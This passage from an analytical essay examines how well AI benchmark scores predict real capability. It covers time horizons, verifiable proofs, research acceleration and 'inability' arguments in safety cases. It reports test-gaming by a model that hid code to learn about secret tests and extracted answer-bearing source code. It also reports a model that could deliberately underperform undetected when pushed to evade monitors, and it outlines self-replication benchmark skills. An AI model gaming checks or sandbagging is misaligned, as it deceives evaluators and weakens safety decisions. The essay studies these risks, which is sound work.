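Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons at 80% success and comparing these with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which would be about 9 minutes.

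Naam is right that the gap is large, but the exact ratios are uncertain. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, well beyond the 16 hours above which METR considered its own measurements unreliable. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Real requests may be contradictory or depend on a file that no longer exists, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

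Take the earlier example of an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours and a slope of 0.6. Now make 15% of all tasks impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% overall, the agent has to complete 0.80/0.85 = 94% of the possible ones, and it does that only on tasks of up to

12 hours × (0.06/0.94)^(1/0.6) ≈ 7 minutes

The measured horizon is ten times shorter, although the agent has not changed. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of Naam's gap, depending on how common they are at OpenAI and Google. Whatever the cause, employers will see a shorter horizon in daily work than on the benchmark.

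### Proofs that a program can check

The most impressive AI research results of 2026 came from mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof, was ready the day after the models found the proof. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. *The Quantum Insider* (November 2026) reports that the startup's system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

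These problems were certainly not simple, but no evaluator could have measured how long they take people, because nobody had ever solved them. If models had to master all easier work before harder work, a system that settles a problem open for 35 years should also be able to design a useful evaluation. The comparison is inexact because METR's update covers public models and the proofs came from unreleased ones, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

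A more plausible explanation is that proofs can be checked, so a program can reward correct answers automatically during training. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

Checking also helps while the model works, because the model can try many times and keep the answers that pass. Even if only 1% of attempts are right, 500 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, and a perfect checker will find it.

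The checker has to be very reliable. If it accepts every correct answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance that an attempt is right. With p = 1%:

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |

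Lean is close to the top row, provided someone has stated the theorem correctly. A colleague's first impression of a research proposal is probably nearer the bottom.

The proofs therefore show that the models succeeded in at least one attempt, which is closer to pass@k than to reliability. They also provide little evidence about the failure rate, because laboratories seldom announce the conjectures they tried and failed to prove. Mathematicians had identified both conjectures as important long before the models began, so the models did not have to choose the research question.

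### Is checkability a better predictor than simplicity?

Test scores probably carry over to the kinds of research work that developers train models on most. If success depended on how simple a task is, models would have succeeded at evaluation design long before famous conjectures. Success on famous conjectures came first, as we would expect if success depends on how easily results can be checked. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, fits this pattern. METR judged the model substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

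But checkability has too many exceptions to be a rule. Anyone can see whether a cup of coffee is ready, yet in a January note METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A program can often check whether an agent has changed a setting on a computer, but models are still far worse at operating a computer by sight than at writing software. Both tasks require the agent to see or move well, and checking the result only shows that it has failed.

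In OpenAI's figures, too, agents did not consistently do better at work that is easier to check. Engineers can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, but agents succeeded at work on inference code only a quarter of the time. This may be because such code has to fit a large existing system, or because proper tests need expensive hardware. Agents did well at spotting problems in a training run, which seems to depend more on judgment.

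Training may explain some of these exceptions. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, even though a program scores its tasks. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on the benchmark's format, which gives the model no external tools. It could also have missed a change, because the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. If the training explanation is right, checkability matters largely because it makes training possible, and a checkable task that developers have not trained models on may remain hard.

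Automatic checking can also make a model look better than it is, if the model can fool the checker. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

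Evaluators could separate the two benefits of checking by giving agents the same tasks twice, once with a checker they can run as often as they like and once with the checker hidden until the end. If agents do equally well both times, feedback during the work matters little, and their advantage on checkable tasks must come from training or from something else those tasks have in common.

### From test scores to the speed of research

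Another way to test whether scores carry over is to check whether research speeds up as they rise. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

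Outsiders can't check how well benchmark trends match this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. An acceleration in benchmark scores is a sign of faster research, but more computing power or training aimed at the benchmarks can also cause it.

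A speed-up of about two is compatible with much larger gains on tests. If AI makes a share f of the research work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With half the work ten times as fast, that is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. Even if agents did that half instantly, research would only be twice as fast, because people would still spend as long as before on the other half. OpenAI expects the same thing to happen in its own research, with the work that is hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' time.

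## Can failure on a simple task rule out a harder ability?

Developers also use simple tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. They may want to know, for example, whether it could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. They can't stage a real attack, so they test the model on easier parts of one. If it fails those, they conclude that it couldn't help with a whole attack. This is called an inability argument, and it works only if models that can do the complex task rarely or never fail the simple one.

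### How an inability argument is built

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument about cyberattacks. A safety case, already used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable.

The developer first lists ways the model could cause harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer has to examine at least the scenarios that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones either.

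The developer next chooses proxy tasks, concrete exercises that stand in for the real activity. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find text hidden in a computer system. The developer then sets a threshold. In the example, the model must not raise a non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that they brought out everything the model could do.

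The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might be wrong. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument as an illustration, without claiming that it would be sufficient or sound.

The argument relies on an ordered hierarchy of difficulty in two places. Failure in easy scenarios has to imply failure in hard ones, and failure on the proxy task has to imply failure at the real activity. The first inference is risky if "easiest" means easiest for a human attacker, because tasks can rank differently in difficulty for models.

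*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the skills an AI agent would need for a dangerous ability, copying itself to other computers without human help. It covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), setting up the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. These areas contain 86 tasks in 20 families, many of them with easier and harder versions. An evaluator can therefore see which parts a model fails without letting it attempt the whole process.

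### Inability arguments in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains several inability arguments. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, with Critical the higher level. For biological risks, it ran three tests of what it considers an important bottleneck for the Critical level. GPT-5.6 did not exceed the threshold on any of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

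The model exceeded the threshold for the High level on three of four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. If all four tests had measured indispensable skills, the one failure would have ruled out the High level. OpenAI evidently did not trust any single test enough to rule it out on that basis.

OpenAI tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, for the Critical level in cybersecurity. Sol fell short, and OpenAI concluded that two smaller versions would too, because they had done worse on simpler tests. This assumes that a weaker model can't do anything a stronger one can't. That is usually reasonable within one family of models, but the results on choosing a model for each question showed that weaker models do have some predictable advantages.

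Such conclusions can also go out of date quickly. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra is a different model, so this does not mean that the conclusion about GPT-5.6 was wrong.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on the same reasoning. Google defines each critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. If Google finds that a model has reached none of these levels, it considers the risk acceptable.

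Arguments that a model lacks an ability become harder to make as models improve, because there are fewer simple tasks left for them to fail. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had reached the top of many of the company's most concrete tests, which left it with noisier evidence, such as performance trends and reports from staff. Anthropic also said it would put less emphasis on whether a test can "rule in" or "rule out" a capability.

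Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests were saturated, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic still uses inability arguments, though. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below a higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1.

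### Is the simple task really necessary?

A failure on a simple task is informative only if the complex task requires the skill the model lacks, as in the pair of questions about John's houses.

Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the real capability. But they call a proxy task adequate only if a score below the threshold implies that the risk is of no concern. That is a much stricter requirement than correlation. In the first section's example, where the correlation was 0.8, one in ten of the models that failed the simple task still passed the complex one.

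Evaluators can test whether a component is necessary by also running a safe version of the whole task. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which GPT-5.6 Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If some models completed the simulation but failed a component test, that component would not be necessary, at least in the simulation. The institute cautions that its simulated networks are smaller and simpler than real ones.

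### Could something else replace the missing skill?

A model that fails to sort a long list without tools may still succeed at a larger task in which it can run programs. It may also succeed if it can use a method that avoids the difficult step, or if strength in one ability compensates for weakness in another.

A person can also supply the missing skill. If a model can do nine of a task's ten steps, it can't complete the task alone, but it may be very useful to somebody who can do the tenth. An evaluator therefore has to say whether they are claiming that the model can't complete the task alone or that it can't help a particular kind of person.

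Goemans and colleagues distinguish experiments in which people use the model through a chat window from tests in which an agent works by itself. A technically skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with the model, so chat experiments alone might miss the danger.

### Was the model tested at its best?

A poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model fail. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend trying many prompts, giving the model tools and a scaffold, and training it further on similar tasks. They advise evaluators to continue until they see no more spurious failures and extra effort brings little improvement, and then to have someone independent review the records of individual runs.

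Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. On one of OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, which has a threshold of 80%, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score was 83.8%. The true figure is probably in between, but the lower score alone would have been poor evidence of inability. To address this problem, Anthropic also tests a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For its automated biological and chemical tests, it reports the highest score from several versions.

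Other people may also get better performance from a model than its developer did. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" on what its models can do, and Google warns that others may work much harder to bring out a capability than it did when testing for it. Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin. If harm becomes plausible at a score of 60% and better prompting might add 15 points, they should worry about any model that scores above 45%.

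A model might also fail on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models, but OpenAI reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

### Was the failure just bad luck?

A few failures in a row, such as failing all six attempts at a prompt in *Humanity's First Exam*, do not prove that a model can't do a task. Ten failures in ten independent attempts rule out only success rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

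The number of attempts a test allows should depend on how the ability could be used. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is a poor assistant, but it could still be dangerous if an attacker can use it against an organisation thousands of times. Pass@k is therefore usually a better measure than the single-attempt success rate when arguing that a model lacks an ability. *RepliBench* used pass@10, and OpenAI used pass@4 for one of its three tests at the Critical level.

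### How much does one failure lower the probability?

None of these four conditions is certain. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future safety cases could give each claim a probability instead of treating it as true. If each condition had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 81%.

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should then change an evaluator's mind. Let A mean that the model has the hard ability and F that it fails the simple task:

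P(A | F) = P(A) × P(F | A) / [P(A) × P(F | A) + P(not A) × P(F | not A)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(F | A) is the chance that a model with the hard ability fails the simple task.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 30% chance that the model has the hard ability. Suppose also that 60% of models without the ability fail the simple task, compared with 8% of models that have it. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

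| | Fail the simple task | Pass the simple task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the hard ability | 24 | 276 | 300 |
| Lack the hard ability | 420 | 280 | 700 |

Of the 444 models that fail, 24 have the hard ability, so a failure lowers the probability that a model has it from 30% to about 5%. If 50% of the capable models failed instead of 8%, 150 of the 570 failures would come from capable models. A failure would then lower the probability only to about 26%, so the test would hardly be worth running.

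The assumed rates of 8% and 50% are close to the shares of easy questions that GPT-4 Turbo and Baichuan2 7B failed after solving the harder question in the pair, but they are not estimates for dangerous tasks, where the rate depends on the four conditions above. If the simple task is not necessary for the dangerous one, or the evaluator forgot to provide a tool, more of the capable models will fail the simple task.

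It is also hard to measure, because the evaluator needs models that already have the dangerous ability. One option is to wait until a new model has it, then give that model the old component tests. For example, OpenAI could give GPT-6 Astra the tests it used to rule out the Critical level for GPT-5.6. If Astra failed them, they would be poor tests for ruling out the ability. If it passed, that would be some evidence for the tests, but from only one model.

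If the starting probability is 80% instead of 30%, the same failure, with the 8% rate, still leaves a 35% chance that the model has the ability. AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* makes the related point that confidence in an inability argument should decrease as test results approach the danger threshold. A failure that was convincing evidence for a weak model may not be enough for its successor.

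### Why ten failures may not count as ten

With the 8% rate, two independent failures would lower the probability from 30% to 0.8%, and ten would lower it to less than one in a billion. That much confidence isn't justified, because failures on similar items often have the same cause. If a model fails a question because it misreads the table format, it will probably fail nine more questions with the same format, so those nine failures add almost no evidence.

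A fault in the test can even make a long run of failures less convincing than a single one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something in the setup, such as a broken tool, makes every model fail every item. Otherwise the results are independent, and the overall failure rates on a single item are still 8% and 60%. The table shows the probability that the model has the hard ability after it has failed every item:

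| Items failed | If failures are independent | If there may be a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 16% |
| 10 | less than 0.0000001% | 28% |

The probability rises in the last column because even models without the hard ability pass many simple items. If a model fails ten out of ten, the test is most likely broken, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the model. Anthropic has likewise found that a task a leading model never solves is usually broken.

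Evaluators can reduce the problem by using items with different formats, tools and authors. They should also include a few very easy items that any working model will pass. Failing one of these items suggests a fault in the setup.

### What does passing the simple task justify?

In the table of 1,000 models, 276 of the 556 that pass have the hard ability. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model has the ability from 30% to about 50%, which is far from proof but a good reason to look more closely.

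Google's framework sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, and a model that reaches one gets a closer assessment. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6 and applied the precautions for the High level after the model passed three of four component tests. It noted that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

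Passing most of the components does not show that a model has the whole ability either. On *RepliBench*, the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The UK AI Security Institute still concluded that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves. A model may fail a remaining component, make too many errors over a long task, or not know how to combine the parts.

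The worse it would be to miss an ability, the lower its probability must be before an evaluator stops testing for it. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability would be 50 times as bad as having to run a closer test, and that the closer test would reliably find it. The closer test is then worth running whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above 2%. A 5% chance remains after the model has failed the simple task, so the evaluator should still run the closer test.
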